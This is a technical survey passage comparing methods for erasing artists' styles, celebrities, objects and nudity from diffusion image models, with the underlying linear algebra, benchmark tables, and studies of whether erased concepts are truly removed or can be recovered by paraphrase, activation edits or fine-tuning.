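Diffusion models can imitate more than 1,800 artistic styles, according to the UCE paper by Gandikota and colleagues. If every artist objected, removing their styles could take over a thousand edits to one model. Many edits together can do serious damage even when each does little on its own. With UCE, other images may degrade after only ten removals or stay mostly intact after 100, depending largely on how many other concepts the edit protects.

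### Why edits interfere

A cross-attention matrix is linear, so it can't handle one name entirely separately from others with similar embeddings. Suppose UCE erases a single concept with embedding c, and let g be the gap between its target output and its old output. The output for another embedding p then moves by

g (cᵀC⁻¹p),

while the output for c moves by g (cᵀC⁻¹c). The ratio of the two numbers in brackets is the share of the change that p receives. Zhang and colleagues state this as a theorem: if the ratio is at least λ, then p moves at least λ times as far as c. With a ratio of 0.2, for instance, p moves a fifth as far as the erased concept, even if p is in the preservation set.

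These movements add up over many edits. Suppose 100 edits have equally long gaps, and a concept moves by 1% of each gap. The concept moves by a whole gap in total if the gaps all point the same way, but by only about 10% of one if they point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. Redirecting 100 artists to "art" probably moves it by an amount between these two, because the gaps all end at the same output and start from fairly similar ones.

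The size of a matrix also limits how many text embeddings can be edited independently. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, at most 768 embeddings can be linearly independent, and the matrix's outputs for those 768 determine its outputs for all others.

This limit also appears in UCE's formula, where cᵀC⁻¹c is the fraction of the gap that a single erasure closes. Adding up this fraction for every concept on the edit and preservation lists gives

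Σ cᵢᵀC⁻¹cᵢ = Tr(C⁻¹ Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ) ≤ 768.

With 1,000 concepts on the lists, the average is at most 0.77, so erasing a typical one would close no more than about three quarters of its gap. A longer preservation list protects more concepts but makes each erasure less complete.

### Erasing up to 1,000 artists with UCE

Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on a list of 1,000 artists. They erased some, put the rest in the preservation set, and generated images from COCO's captions of everyday scenes. LPIPS measures how much these images differ from the unedited model's.

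| Artists erased | Artists preserved | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unedited) | – | 14.49 | 31.32 | – |
| 1 | 999 | 14.37 | 31.35 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 990 | 15.56 | 31.48 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 15.10 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 85.48 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

FID stayed near 15 up to 100 erasures, then jumped to 72 at 500, while the CLIP score fell from 30.1 to 21.1. COCO captions rarely mention artists, so the damage at 500 erasures extended well beyond art. LPIPS rose much earlier, so the edits were changing ordinary images before they made them less realistic or caused them to match their captions less well.

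Pictures in the styles of artists on neither list are a more sensitive test. The researchers found little interference up to 50 erasures, but quality began to decline above 100, and sample pictures changed visibly after 300.

Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities, but their test can't establish this because they preserved fewer artists as they erased more. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, also erased 100 artists with UCE but preserved only 100 others. They measured an FID of 77.72 and a CLIP score of 19.17, far worse than the 15.09 and 30.08 that Gandikota and colleagues obtained with 900 preserved. The number of artists erased can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both edits. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but the shorter preservation list is the most likely cause.

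An appendix to the UCE paper supports this explanation. The researchers erased the styles of ten artists, varied the number of artists they preserved from zero to 1,500, and measured changes in the styles of 100 artists on neither list. Those changes almost disappeared once they preserved at least 500. By this measure, erasing even ten artists requires preserving several hundred others to protect the artists on neither list.

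### Styles, professions and nudity in one model

UCE can also combine erasure, debiasing and moderation, since these edits differ only in their targets. Gandikota and colleagues edited one model to erase 100 artists' styles, debias 35 professions and moderate nudity. The model's average deviation from an even gender split was 0.27, compared with 0.22 for a model with only the debiasing edits.

Compared with debiasing alone, the combined edit reduced the deviation for some professions and increased it for others. The deviation fell from 0.20 to 0.03 for analysts and from 0.20 to 0.09 for doctors, but rose from 0.03 to 0.14 for cooks. The combined edit reduced nudity detections by 58%, compared with 49% for the nudity edit alone.

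Gandikota and colleagues say the combined model is about as effective as separate ones. The figures support this for gender and nudity, but the paper gives no score for how well the combined model removed the 100 styles.

### Removing concepts one after another

A simultaneous edit handles all the requests together. But requests often arrive over time, and a company may apply each new edit to the model it has already edited. Errors can accumulate across these sequential edits. If the first edit slightly changes the output for "art", the second redirects its artist to the changed version. If the first edit slightly changes the output for a preserved concept, the second edit also treats that new output as correct, so it does not correct the change.

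Kumar and colleagues compared removing up to ten concepts sequentially and simultaneously on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and two sizes of Infinity. Their score gives equal weight to removing the unwanted concepts and keeping others. In the sequential test, the scores of UCE and LocoEdit fell sharply as more concepts were removed, for both styles and objects. Both methods did better in the simultaneous test but still fell further behind BLOCK, whose score declined only gradually in both tests. Redirecting ten sets of transcoder features one at a time gives the same result as redirecting them together, so the choice of procedure makes no difference for BLOCK.

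UCE's formula doesn't make this sharp decline inevitable. Suppose a user erases c₁ and later c₂. Before the second edit, the user adds c₁ to the preservation set, keeps the rest of the set and the penalty unchanged, and takes the target v₂* from the original model. The second edit then gives

W₂ = W₁ + (v₂* − W₁c₂)c₂ᵀC₂⁻¹, with C₂ = C₁ + c₂c₂ᵀ.

The simultaneous solution W satisfies WC₂ = W₁C₁ + v₂*c₂ᵀ. Replacing C₁ with C₂ − c₂c₂ᵀ and multiplying by C₂⁻¹ gives exactly the same matrix. A sequence of UCE edits therefore does worse than a simultaneous edit only if later steps leave out the earlier ones, change the penalty or take targets from an already edited model. Repeating the sequential test without these three faults would distinguish UCE's own limits from problems caused by how people apply it.

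A simultaneous edit can still harm other concepts, because closed-form methods protect only a finite list and users can write prompts outside it. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, which reported UCE's collapse after 100 successive removals, attributes such failures to changes that build up on unprotected prompts.

### MACE: one adapter per concept

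Lu and colleagues developed MACE to remove large numbers of concepts. It addresses another weakness of editing only a concept's name. The text encoder spreads information about the name to later tokens, so when Lu's team replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

The method has three steps:

1. A closed-form edit changes the keys and values of the words around the name. In a prompt about an airplane, for example, the other words receive the keys and values they would have if the prompt mentioned "sky" instead. The name's own keys and values stay as they were.
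2. For each concept, gradient training produces a LoRA adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. Training uses eight generated pictures of the concept and 50 gradient steps. A segmentation program marks where the concept appears, and training reduces the attention that those areas give to its name.
3. A second least-squares formula merges the adapters into one set of weights. For each concept's embeddings, the merged matrix should give the output that the concept's own adapter would give, while embeddings from ordinary COCO captions should keep their original outputs.

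Training focuses on the later denoising steps, when a face becomes a particular person. The early steps produce a vague face that could be almost anyone, so changing them to remove Bill Clinton could also affect images of Bill Murray.

Lu and colleagues tested these parts by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then running a celebrity detector on generated pictures of them and of 100 celebrities they had not erased.

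| Version of MACE | Erased celebrities recognized | Other celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| First closed-form edit only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| With adapters merged by weighted average | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| With adapters merged by the formula | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| With the formula and a focus on later steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Averaging the adapters removed almost every celebrity targeted for erasure, but also most of the other celebrities. The merging formula and the focus on later steps each restored many of these others, so MACE's performance depends on both.

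In the test with 100 erased and 100 preserved artists, MACE had an FID of 12.71, compared with 77.72 for UCE. For preserved artists, the CLIP score was 28.9 in the unedited model, 28.6 with MACE and 25.7 with UCE. For erased artists, UCE's score was lower than MACE's (21.3 against 22.6), but some of that difference probably reflects general damage, since UCE's score on ordinary captions had also dropped sharply.

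### SPEED: using only free directions

Li and colleagues avoid adapters and instead restrict which changes the formula can make. Let ΔW be the change to a matrix, and let C₀ hold the preserved concepts' embeddings as its columns. A preserved embedding p keeps its output if

(W_old + ΔW)p = W_old p,

which simplifies to ΔW p = 0. Applying this to every preserved concept gives the null-space condition

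ΔW C₀ = 0.

Each row of ΔW must therefore be perpendicular to every preserved embedding. To find the permitted directions, SPEED splits C₀C₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions, each with a number showing how strongly the preserved embeddings use it. If that number is zero for a direction u, then

uᵀC₀C₀ᵀu = ‖C₀ᵀu‖² = 0,

so u is perpendicular to all the preserved embeddings. If U₀ has these directions as its columns, each with length one, the matrix N = U₀U₀ᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies along them and removes the rest. Since NC₀ = 0, any change of the form ΔW = DN satisfies the condition, whatever matrix D is.

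SPEED then solves for the change that brings the erased concepts close to their anchors, with a penalty on the size of the change. For a single concept with gap g, and leaving out SPEED's further constraints, the solution is

ΔW = g(Nc)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Nc‖²).

In a two-dimensional example, the erased concept is c = (1, 0) and a preserved neighbour is (0.6, 0.8). The only free direction is (0.8, −0.6), so Nc is (0.64, −0.48) and ‖Nc‖² is 0.64. The edit leaves the neighbour exactly in place but moves the erased concept only 0.64/1.64, or 39%, of the way to its target. A smaller penalty would move the concept further. If c were a combination of preserved embeddings, Nc would be zero and the formula couldn't erase the concept at all.

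Long preservation lists cause the same problem. The number of free directions is 768 minus the number of linearly independent preserved embeddings, so a list of 1,000 varied names could leave none. An earlier null-space method for language models also allows edits along directions in which the preserved embeddings have only small components, but this reintroduces some error in the preserved concepts.

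Li and colleagues therefore shorten the list of concepts to preserve. They first compute an erasure without any preservation set, measure how far it would move each listed concept, and keep only those that would move more than average. They then add slightly altered copies of the remaining embeddings to cover more of the space around them. Finally, they keep the outputs unchanged for the empty prompt and for the marker that begins every prompt.

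These additions matter more than the null-space condition itself. After erasing Van Gogh's style, the researchers measured the FID between original and edited pictures in the styles of four other painters. The average was 50 with the null-space condition alone, worse than UCE's 44. Fixing the two outputs and shortening the list lowered it to 38, and adding the altered copies lowered it to 29.

### Exact targets and rotations

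Double Projections, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the same null-space condition but drops the penalty. For one concept, the change is

ΔW = g(Nc)ᵀ / ‖Nc‖².

In the two-dimensional example, the erased concept now reaches its target exactly and the neighbour still doesn't move. But as c gets closer to a combination of preserved embeddings, Nc gets shorter and the matrix has to change more, which puts unlisted concepts at greater risk. An optional first projection reduces this risk by changing the target from a single anchor to the combination of several safe concepts that lies closest to c.

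Even listed concepts were not fully protected. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, which mixes in information about a token's position and neighbours, so the embedding of a name in a real prompt differs a little from the one on the list. On Flux, where they edited embedding layers instead, removing one object lowered recognition of the other nine by an average of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for UCE. They removed objects one at a time, so this result doesn't show how the method handles long lists of removals.

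*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* presents OCE, a method that multiplies the old matrix by a rotation or reflection Q instead of adding a change to it:

W = QW_old, with QᵀQ = I.

Multiplying by such a matrix preserves the lengths of the weight matrix's columns and the angles between them. The argument for this restriction comes from a small experiment with a single prompt, "cat", which is weak evidence for a general rule. Halving the key and value weights had little effect on the picture, rotating all the columns together changed its meaning, and rotating each column separately badly damaged it.

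Let the columns of A be the old outputs for the erased and preserved concepts, and the columns of B the outputs those concepts should have. Minimizing ‖QA − B‖² over Q has the standard closed-form solution Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of BAᵀ.

Matching each erased concept to its own anchor can create conflicts when many concepts are erased. OCE therefore treats the erased concepts as a group and discourages their outputs from lying in directions that the anchors don't use. It still protects preserved concepts individually. In a test with 100 celebrities, this change reduced recognition of the erased celebrities from 7.6% to 3.4% and raised recognition of the rest from 91.4% to 94.4%. However, an erased concept may end up between several anchors, so OCE suits removal better than precise replacement.

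### Comparing methods on 100 celebrities

Li et al. and the OCE paper report results for erasing 100 celebrities while trying to keep 100 others. In each pair of percentages in the table, the first is for the erased celebrities (lower is better) and the second is for the others (higher is better).

| Method | Test by Li and colleagues | Test in the OCE paper | Time for 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
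| Unedited | 90.2% / 89.7% | 99.2% / 97.5% | – |
| UCE | 0.0% / 20.9% | 58.7% / 76.8% | 2 seconds |
| MACE | 4.8% / 80.2% | 8.0% / 91.6% | About 30 minutes |
| SPEED | 5.9% / 85.5% | 5.2% / 92.7% | 5 seconds |
| OCE | – | 3.4% / 94.4% | 4 seconds |

UCE's results differed between the two tests. In the first, it removed all the targeted celebrities but made most of the others unrecognizable. In the second, it left more than half of the targeted celebrities recognizable but preserved the others much better. The OCE paper follows the set-up of Li and colleagues, so the difference may come from UCE's settings, such as the weight on preserved concepts. UCE failed to combine removal with preservation in either test, but neither result reliably measures its best performance at this scale.

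SPEED preserved other celebrities slightly better than MACE in both tests and was far faster. The OCE paper points out that SPEED's time doesn't include preparing its preservation set. OCE's lead over SPEED is small and comes from a test run by OCE's own developers.

All these methods became less effective as the number of removals grew. Li and colleagues measured this with the harmonic mean of removal and preservation. As the number of removed celebrities rose from 10 to 100, it fell from 92.8 to 87.1 for MACE and from 93.4 to 89.6 for SPEED. OCE's fell from 98.1 to 95.5 in its own paper. Lu and colleagues warn that this decline could become a problem when removing thousands of concepts.

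### Sparse edits and larger models

Concepts can be harder to remove from larger models. Novello and Tonello found that closed-form methods were often much less effective on SD-XL, whose key and value matrices have 340 million weights, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method, SPACE, adds the sum of the new weights' absolute values to UCE's objective as a penalty. The resulting objective can't be solved in one step, so SPACE alternates up to 1,000 times between taking a step that improves UCE's objective and moving every weight towards zero by a small fixed amount. If that amount is 0.01, a weight of 0.03 becomes 0.02 and a weight of 0.005 becomes zero. The process takes less than two minutes and leaves 80–90% of the key and value weights at zero.

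SPACE removed more nudity from SD-XL than the other closed-form methods. On I2P prompts, it reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 61 to 16, while UCE reduced it to 37 and SPEED to 51.

Erasing Van Gogh with SPACE weakened Picasso's style more than Van Gogh's. CLIP still recognized Van Gogh's style in 72% of the pictures, compared with 86% after UCE. Recognition of Picasso's style fell from 100% to 58% with SPACE, but only to 98% with UCE. When SPACE erased Van Gogh and Monet together, recognition of Picasso was 92%, so the damage doesn't simply grow with the number of removals. SPACE sets most of the weights to zero, which may weaken some styles regardless of which artist is being erased.

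Novello and Tonello erased at most three artists at once, so their results don't show whether sparse edits reduce interference among many removals. The numerical results for MACE, SPEED and OCE on 100 celebrities all come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Li and colleagues show sample pictures from SD-XL and Stable Diffusion 3, and the OCE paper shows some from Flux, but these cover only a few concepts. Kumar and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux with at most ten removals.

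## Is the concept gone, or only cut off from its name?

After a successful erasure, a prompt that names the concept no longer produces it. The model may have lost the ability to draw the concept (removal), or it may still be able to draw it but no longer do so in response to the name (suppression). Most tests of erasure use prompts that contain the name, so they give the same result in both cases.

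Some researchers aim only for suppression. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, define the goal of erasure in terms of "concept risk":

R = E[φ(M(p))].

Here p is a random prompt that made the original model draw the concept, and M(p) is the new model's picture. φ is 1 if the concept appears and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average. The method leaves the image generator unchanged and trains only the text encoder, until another network can no longer distinguish the embeddings of prompts with the concept from those of similar prompts without it. A model can therefore have a concept risk of zero and still contain everything needed to draw the concept.

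### Why a cross-attention edit probably suppresses

UCE changes only the key and value matrices in cross-attention. The self-attention and convolutional layers, which play a large part in turning noise into shapes and brushwork, keep their old weights. Since UCE's new matrices have the form W_old R, the edit has the same effect as multiplying the text embeddings by R before they reach the original model.

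Editing may also barely change what the model generates without a prompt. SPEED deliberately keeps the outputs for the empty prompt unchanged, so the edited model should predict nearly the same noise as the original for that prompt and generate the erased concept by chance about as often as before. BLOCK replaces the layer where text enters and also leaves the rest of the generator unchanged.

Fine-tuning can change the layers that draw the picture, so it could in principle remove a concept. Whether it does depends on both its training goal and which weights it changes.

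### Descriptions that avoid the name

If an edit only cuts a concept off from its name, other phrases may still produce it. For example, if UCE redirects "Snoopy" to "dog", a user could still ask for "Charlie Brown's dog". The edit barely affects the embeddings in that prompt if they have little overlap with the update direction. Putting "dog" in the preservation set could make this worse, because the formula then turns the update away from "dog" and probably from "Charlie Brown's dog" too.

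Image generators can depict a character from a description that omits its name. *SHIFT* (2026) reports CLIP scores for how well pictures match the word "Snoopy". Before any intervention, the score was 28.0 for prompts with the name, 25.4 for "the Peanuts dog" and 24.6 for "Charlie Brown's dog". The paper's method suppresses a concept by changing the model's activations during generation. Although it used a direction estimated from the name alone, the scores for both descriptions fell to about 17. Suppression inside the image network can therefore carry over to descriptions, although this test used only one seed.

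*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, a 2026 abstract from the machine learning conference ICML, reports that paraphrases which evoke a concept without naming it "consistently bypass the edit" when the edit is closed-form. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) found more mixed results. Most erasure methods were vulnerable to indirect descriptions in general but fairly robust to them for celebrities and copyrighted content, although Donald Trump was an exception for some methods. Results from a few concepts may therefore not apply to others. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that includes indirect prompts, covers 206 concepts.

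### Editing what the layer produces

The ICML abstract appears to describe an earlier version of CASE, a method from POSTECH in South Korea. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* that closed-form methods represent a concept too narrowly. A text embedding describes the prompt, whereas the output of a cross-attention layer also depends on the unfinished picture, the denoising step and the layer.

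To compare the two representations, they took six short prompts for each concept, such as "painting by" and an artist's name, and found the main directions in which the prompts' text embeddings and cross-attention outputs each varied. They trained a simple classifier on each set of directions and tested it on new, more varied prompts for the same concept. Recall, the share of these prompts that the classifier recognized, was about five times higher with the cross-attention outputs than with the text embeddings.

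This result concerns a classifier, not generated pictures, and recall doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake other prompts for the concept. But the result suggests that an edit based on cross-attention outputs could cover wordings that nobody listed.

CASE runs the original model on the six prompts with ten random seeds and ten denoising steps. At each step, it averages every cross-attention layer's output over the picture, which gives 600 vectors per layer. It keeps the directions that account for 95% of their variation and does the same for the concepts to preserve. Let P_F be the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along the unwanted concept's directions, and P_R the corresponding matrix for the preserved concepts. CASE computes

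E = I − P_F(I − P_R)

and replaces W_k with EW_k and W_v with EW_v. For any vector x, (I − P_R)x is the part of x that lies outside the preserved directions. CASE subtracts the portion of this part that lies along the unwanted concept's directions. A vector within the preserved directions therefore stays the same.

For example, suppose the unwanted concept's direction is (1, 0) and the preserved concept's is (0.6, 0.8). E then has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0, 1). It leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged and shortens (1, 0) to (0.36, 0), so about a third of the unwanted concept remains. If the two directions were perpendicular, none of it would remain.

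UCE's W_old R changes the text embedding before the old matrix acts on it, while CASE's EW_old changes the matrix's result, whichever words produced it. CASE's approach makes more sense for values than for keys. A layer's output is an average of values, so directions found in that output are also meaningful for W_v. Keys only determine where a word applies and needn't use the same directions.

Moon and colleagues tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 10,000 varied prompts for each erased concept. In each pair below, the first figure is the share of pictures in which a detector found the erased concept, and the second is a score for how well other concepts survived.

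| Kind of concept | Unedited | UCE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' styles | 65.5% / 63.6% | 37.2% / 14.0% | 20.7% / 60.1% |
| Characters | 85.5% / 66.3% | 1.1% / 48.2% | 7.7% / 59.8% |
| Celebrities | 68.5% / 62.1% | 0.2% / 47.4% | 10.2% / 60.7% |
| Nudity | 37.7% / 60.9% | 19.6% / 57.1% | 1.6% / 40.2% |

UCE suppressed characters and celebrities more completely than CASE did, so varied wording alone didn't defeat UCE. Moon and colleagues describe the test prompts as direct, so many of them probably contain the name. The test is therefore weak evidence about paraphrases that avoid the name. CASE's clearest advantage is in preserving other characters, celebrities and especially styles. For nudity, where CASE had no list of concepts to preserve, it removed more than UCE but did more damage to related concepts.

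In SD-XL and Flux, edits based on text embeddings hardly reduced the number of unwanted characters, while CASE, which bases its edits on cross-attention outputs, reduced it substantially. CASE suppresses a concept across more wordings, but it leaves the other layers untouched, so it may not remove the concept.

### Finishing a picture that the original model began

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues try to distinguish suppressing a concept from removing it. The team includes Gandikota and Bau, who also developed ESD and UCE. The paper uses "guidance-based avoidance" for steering the model away from a concept and "destruction-based removal" for making the model less likely to draw it even without a prompt.

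Researchers erased ten objects and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. In one test, the original model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finished the picture. If the edited model could no longer draw a church, for example, it should have trouble completing one that the original model had started.

The table shows the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the concept, as reported in the paper's preprint. It includes two methods designed to make the concept itself less likely. Gradient ascent increases the model's error on pictures of the concept. Task Vector first trains the model to generate the concept more often, then changes the weights in the opposite direction.

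| Method | Edited model alone | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The original model alone drew a recognizable concept 78.0% of the time. UCE's edited model came close to that figure when the original model ran the first ten steps. Those steps account for part of this result because they fix much of the layout, but the edited model still had to fill in the details. Models edited with the methods in the bottom two rows rarely did so from the same start.

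ESD-u trains the layers outside cross-attention, which generate the image, yet the concept often returned. Changing these layers is not enough to remove a concept if the training goal covers only the model's predictions for prompts that name it, as ESD-u's does.

The results for gradient ascent look most like removal, but general damage to the model could explain part of them. The classifier recognized unrelated concepts in only 52.2% of that model's pictures, and a model that draws badly in general would also fail to complete a picture of a church.

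Results from other tests were less consistent. When the researchers masked the centre of a picture and had each model fill it in, the classifier recognized the concept in 69.1% of UCE's results and 61.7% of those from gradient ascent. These figures are weak evidence about removal, because the classifier also saw the part of the picture outside the mask. Task Vector did well in most of the tests but could still fill in a recognizable *Starry Night*. When the researchers added randomness to generation and kept the best of several pictures, the concept returned in 21.9% of cases for UCE and 2.7% for gradient ascent.

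Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also looked at what the models drew in place of the erased concepts. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one replacement for each concept, while the two versions of ESD produced more varied pictures. This fits the idea that ESD strips the name of its effect, so the model draws almost as if it had no prompt. On the project page, they conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance, and they warn against judging a method by any single test.

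Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, try to achieve removal by training the model's predictions for the empty prompt as well. They pair each picture of the concept with an edited copy that lacks it, such as a painting in Van Gogh's style and a realistic picture of the same scene. If the painting's latent with added noise is x_t = ax + sε, and z is the latent of the copy, the target for the noise prediction is

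(x_t − az) / s.

Subtracting this noise produces the edited copy instead of the painting. The model learns to predict this noise with both the original prompt and an empty one, so the target no longer depends on the name. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions for the edited copies close to those of the original model.

After this training, a classifier found Van Gogh's style in none of the pictures from standard prompts, compared with 76% before, and FID rose only from 14.0 to 14.7. ESD also lowered the rate on those prompts to 2%, so this result alone can't establish that the style was removed. Deliberate attempts to recover erased concepts have often succeeded against UCE and ESD, but rarely against VisualErase in its developers' tests. VisualErase takes more computation than a closed-form edit because, for styles, it trains all the U-Net's attention layers for 1,000 steps.

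### Restoring a weakened signal

In a separate audit, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked inside edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, testing 13 concepts and six erasure methods. Five of the methods, including UCE, MACE and SPEED, changed only cross-attention.

They ran the original and edited models on matched prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. Using sparse autoencoders, they found about 30 features that responded to the concept in the original model but more weakly after the edit. As the edited model generated new scenes, they gave it the original model's average response on those features. As a control, they added the same amounts to randomly chosen features.

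Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 were suitable for the test. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it significantly more often than in the control, by at least 20 percentage points. By this standard, 40 of the 67 recovered:

| Kind of concept | Combinations tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Artists' styles | 19 | 5 |
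| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

The total of 40 is generous because Shi and colleagues ran the audit with two rules for choosing which layers to change and counted a success under either rule. Separately, the rules gave 22 and 37 recoveries. The researchers describe these results as exploratory because some test scenes had also influenced earlier choices in the study.

The detector could also respond to fragments of an object. After UCE erased bicycles, the intervention produced pictures with repeated bicycle frames in place of the person in the prompt. Nine of the 40 recoveries failed a further check of whether the original scene was still there.

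New tests with a method fixed in advance gave weaker results. For cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures and in none of the control pictures, a difference below the study's own threshold of 20 points. People who judged a sample saw a recognizable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 in the control. On Flux, English springers erased with Double Projections appeared in 11 of 48 pictures, barely more than the 8 of 48 in the control.

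The main difficulty is interpreting a recovery, because the added signal comes from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much the edited model itself retained. Their result does show that later layers can still turn the signal for a cat into an image of a cat, as one would expect if a cross-attention edit blocks the signal and leaves those layers unchanged.

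Failing to recover a concept is also weak evidence that it was removed. The features found by the autoencoders rarely brought back styles, but the simpler method of adding the average difference between all the activations restored the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner.

### Dog pictures and the return of guns

Further training gives clearer evidence because researchers can choose training pictures unrelated to the erased concept. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports an early example. After MACE had erased automobiles from a model and the model was fine-tuned, it generated automobiles again when given the prompt "A photo of an airplane".

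*Erased but Recoverable* tested this more systematically. The study erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then taught the model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. It used three common methods for adapting a model to a new subject (DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion), for 200 steps each.

The paper's main measure is the share of ordinary test prompts, such as "An antique musket gun", that still produce the erased concept, so lower rates are better. CLIP checks whether each picture contains the concept, in this case a gun. SHACE is the paper's own method.

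| Erased concept | Method | Before | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | ESD | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Gun | UCE | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Gun | SHACE | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Van Gogh | ESD | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Van Gogh | UCE | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Van Gogh | SHACE | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Nudity | ESD | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
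| Nudity | UCE | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Nudity | SHACE | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The rates for guns are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 test pictures per model. If so, ESD's model went from 1 picture with a gun to 12 after DreamBooth. UCE's model went from 4 to 5 after DreamBooth, which could easily be chance, and to 7 after Custom Diffusion.

Four photographs of a dog contain no information about guns, so if a model can draw guns again after training on those photographs, it must have kept what it needs to draw them. But in the audits, the original model supplied part of the picture or the signal. ESD's result for guns is therefore some of the best evidence that an erasure only suppressed a concept.

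UCE held up better than ESD for guns and Van Gogh, but not for nudity, where its rate roughly doubled under all three kinds of training. The study also counted pictures with exposed feet, armpits or bellies as nudity, so some of the increase could come from harmless pictures of people.

### Sparing the stable attention heads

SHACE is designed to make an erasure last by controlling which weights it changes. Each head in an attention layer has its own part of the layer's matrices. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on unrelated subjects and found that some heads' outputs hardly changed. In erased models, these stable heads also stayed closer to their original behaviour after fine-tuning than other heads did. The researchers suggest that an erasure stored in stable heads is fragile, because later training tends to restore what those heads originally did.

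They measured stability in two ways. Let U₀ and U be matrices whose columns are the eight main directions of a head's output before and after fine-tuning. The similarity is

‖U₀ᵀU‖² / 8,

which is 1 if both sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. The other measure is how much the average length of the head's output changes. SHACE ranks the heads by both measures and keeps the weights of the 30 most stable cross-attention heads fixed during erasure. It trains the remaining weights towards a target like ESD's.

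With no heads fixed, the rate for guns rose from 0 to 0.34 after DreamBooth. With the 30 stable heads fixed, it rose only to 0.06, but fixing either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones gave a final rate of 0.04. On ordinary prompts, the benefit therefore seems to come from fixing some heads, not from choosing the stable ones. Fixing the stable heads clearly worked better on one of the study's harder tests.

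The same restriction also reduced ESD's rate for guns after DreamBooth from 0.24 to 0.10. It would be easy to apply to UCE too, because UCE's least-squares problem splits into a separate problem for each row of the matrix. An edit could keep the stable heads' rows at their old values without changing the solution for the other rows. But those heads would still respond to the concept's name, so the initial erasure might be weaker.

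SHACE also kept the rate for guns low after 600 steps of DreamBooth (0.08) and when the new subject was a person or a vase (0.04 each). The researchers acknowledge that neither SHACE nor other edits to the weights can guarantee that a model won't relearn a concept if someone trains it on pictures of that concept.

### When is suppression enough?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can reasonably argue that suppression is enough, because its users can send prompts and receive pictures but can't change the weights. The main concern for an artist is then how often those prompts produce imitations, which Farashah and colleagues define as concept risk. Suppression also tends to do less harm to the rest of the model, as the results for UCE and gradient ascent suggest. The company can also filter finished pictures to catch some of what the edit misses.

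Even so, the company has to test descriptions as well as names, since users can ask for a character without naming it. The argument is weaker if the service also accepts pictures, because a tool that fills in or reworks an uploaded picture gives the model visual information that an edit to the text pathway doesn't block. Customers who can fine-tune the model may also bring back a concept by accident, as in the experiments with dog pictures. The company's own later training could do the same, so it needs to repeat its tests after each update.

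Suppressing a concept is not enough when a company publishes the weights and wants the erasure to hold whatever users do with them. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the suppression, and users can also train the model on the concept directly. Even complete removal would achieve little for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because anyone can still download the original weights. It would matter more for a new model whose unedited weights have never been public.
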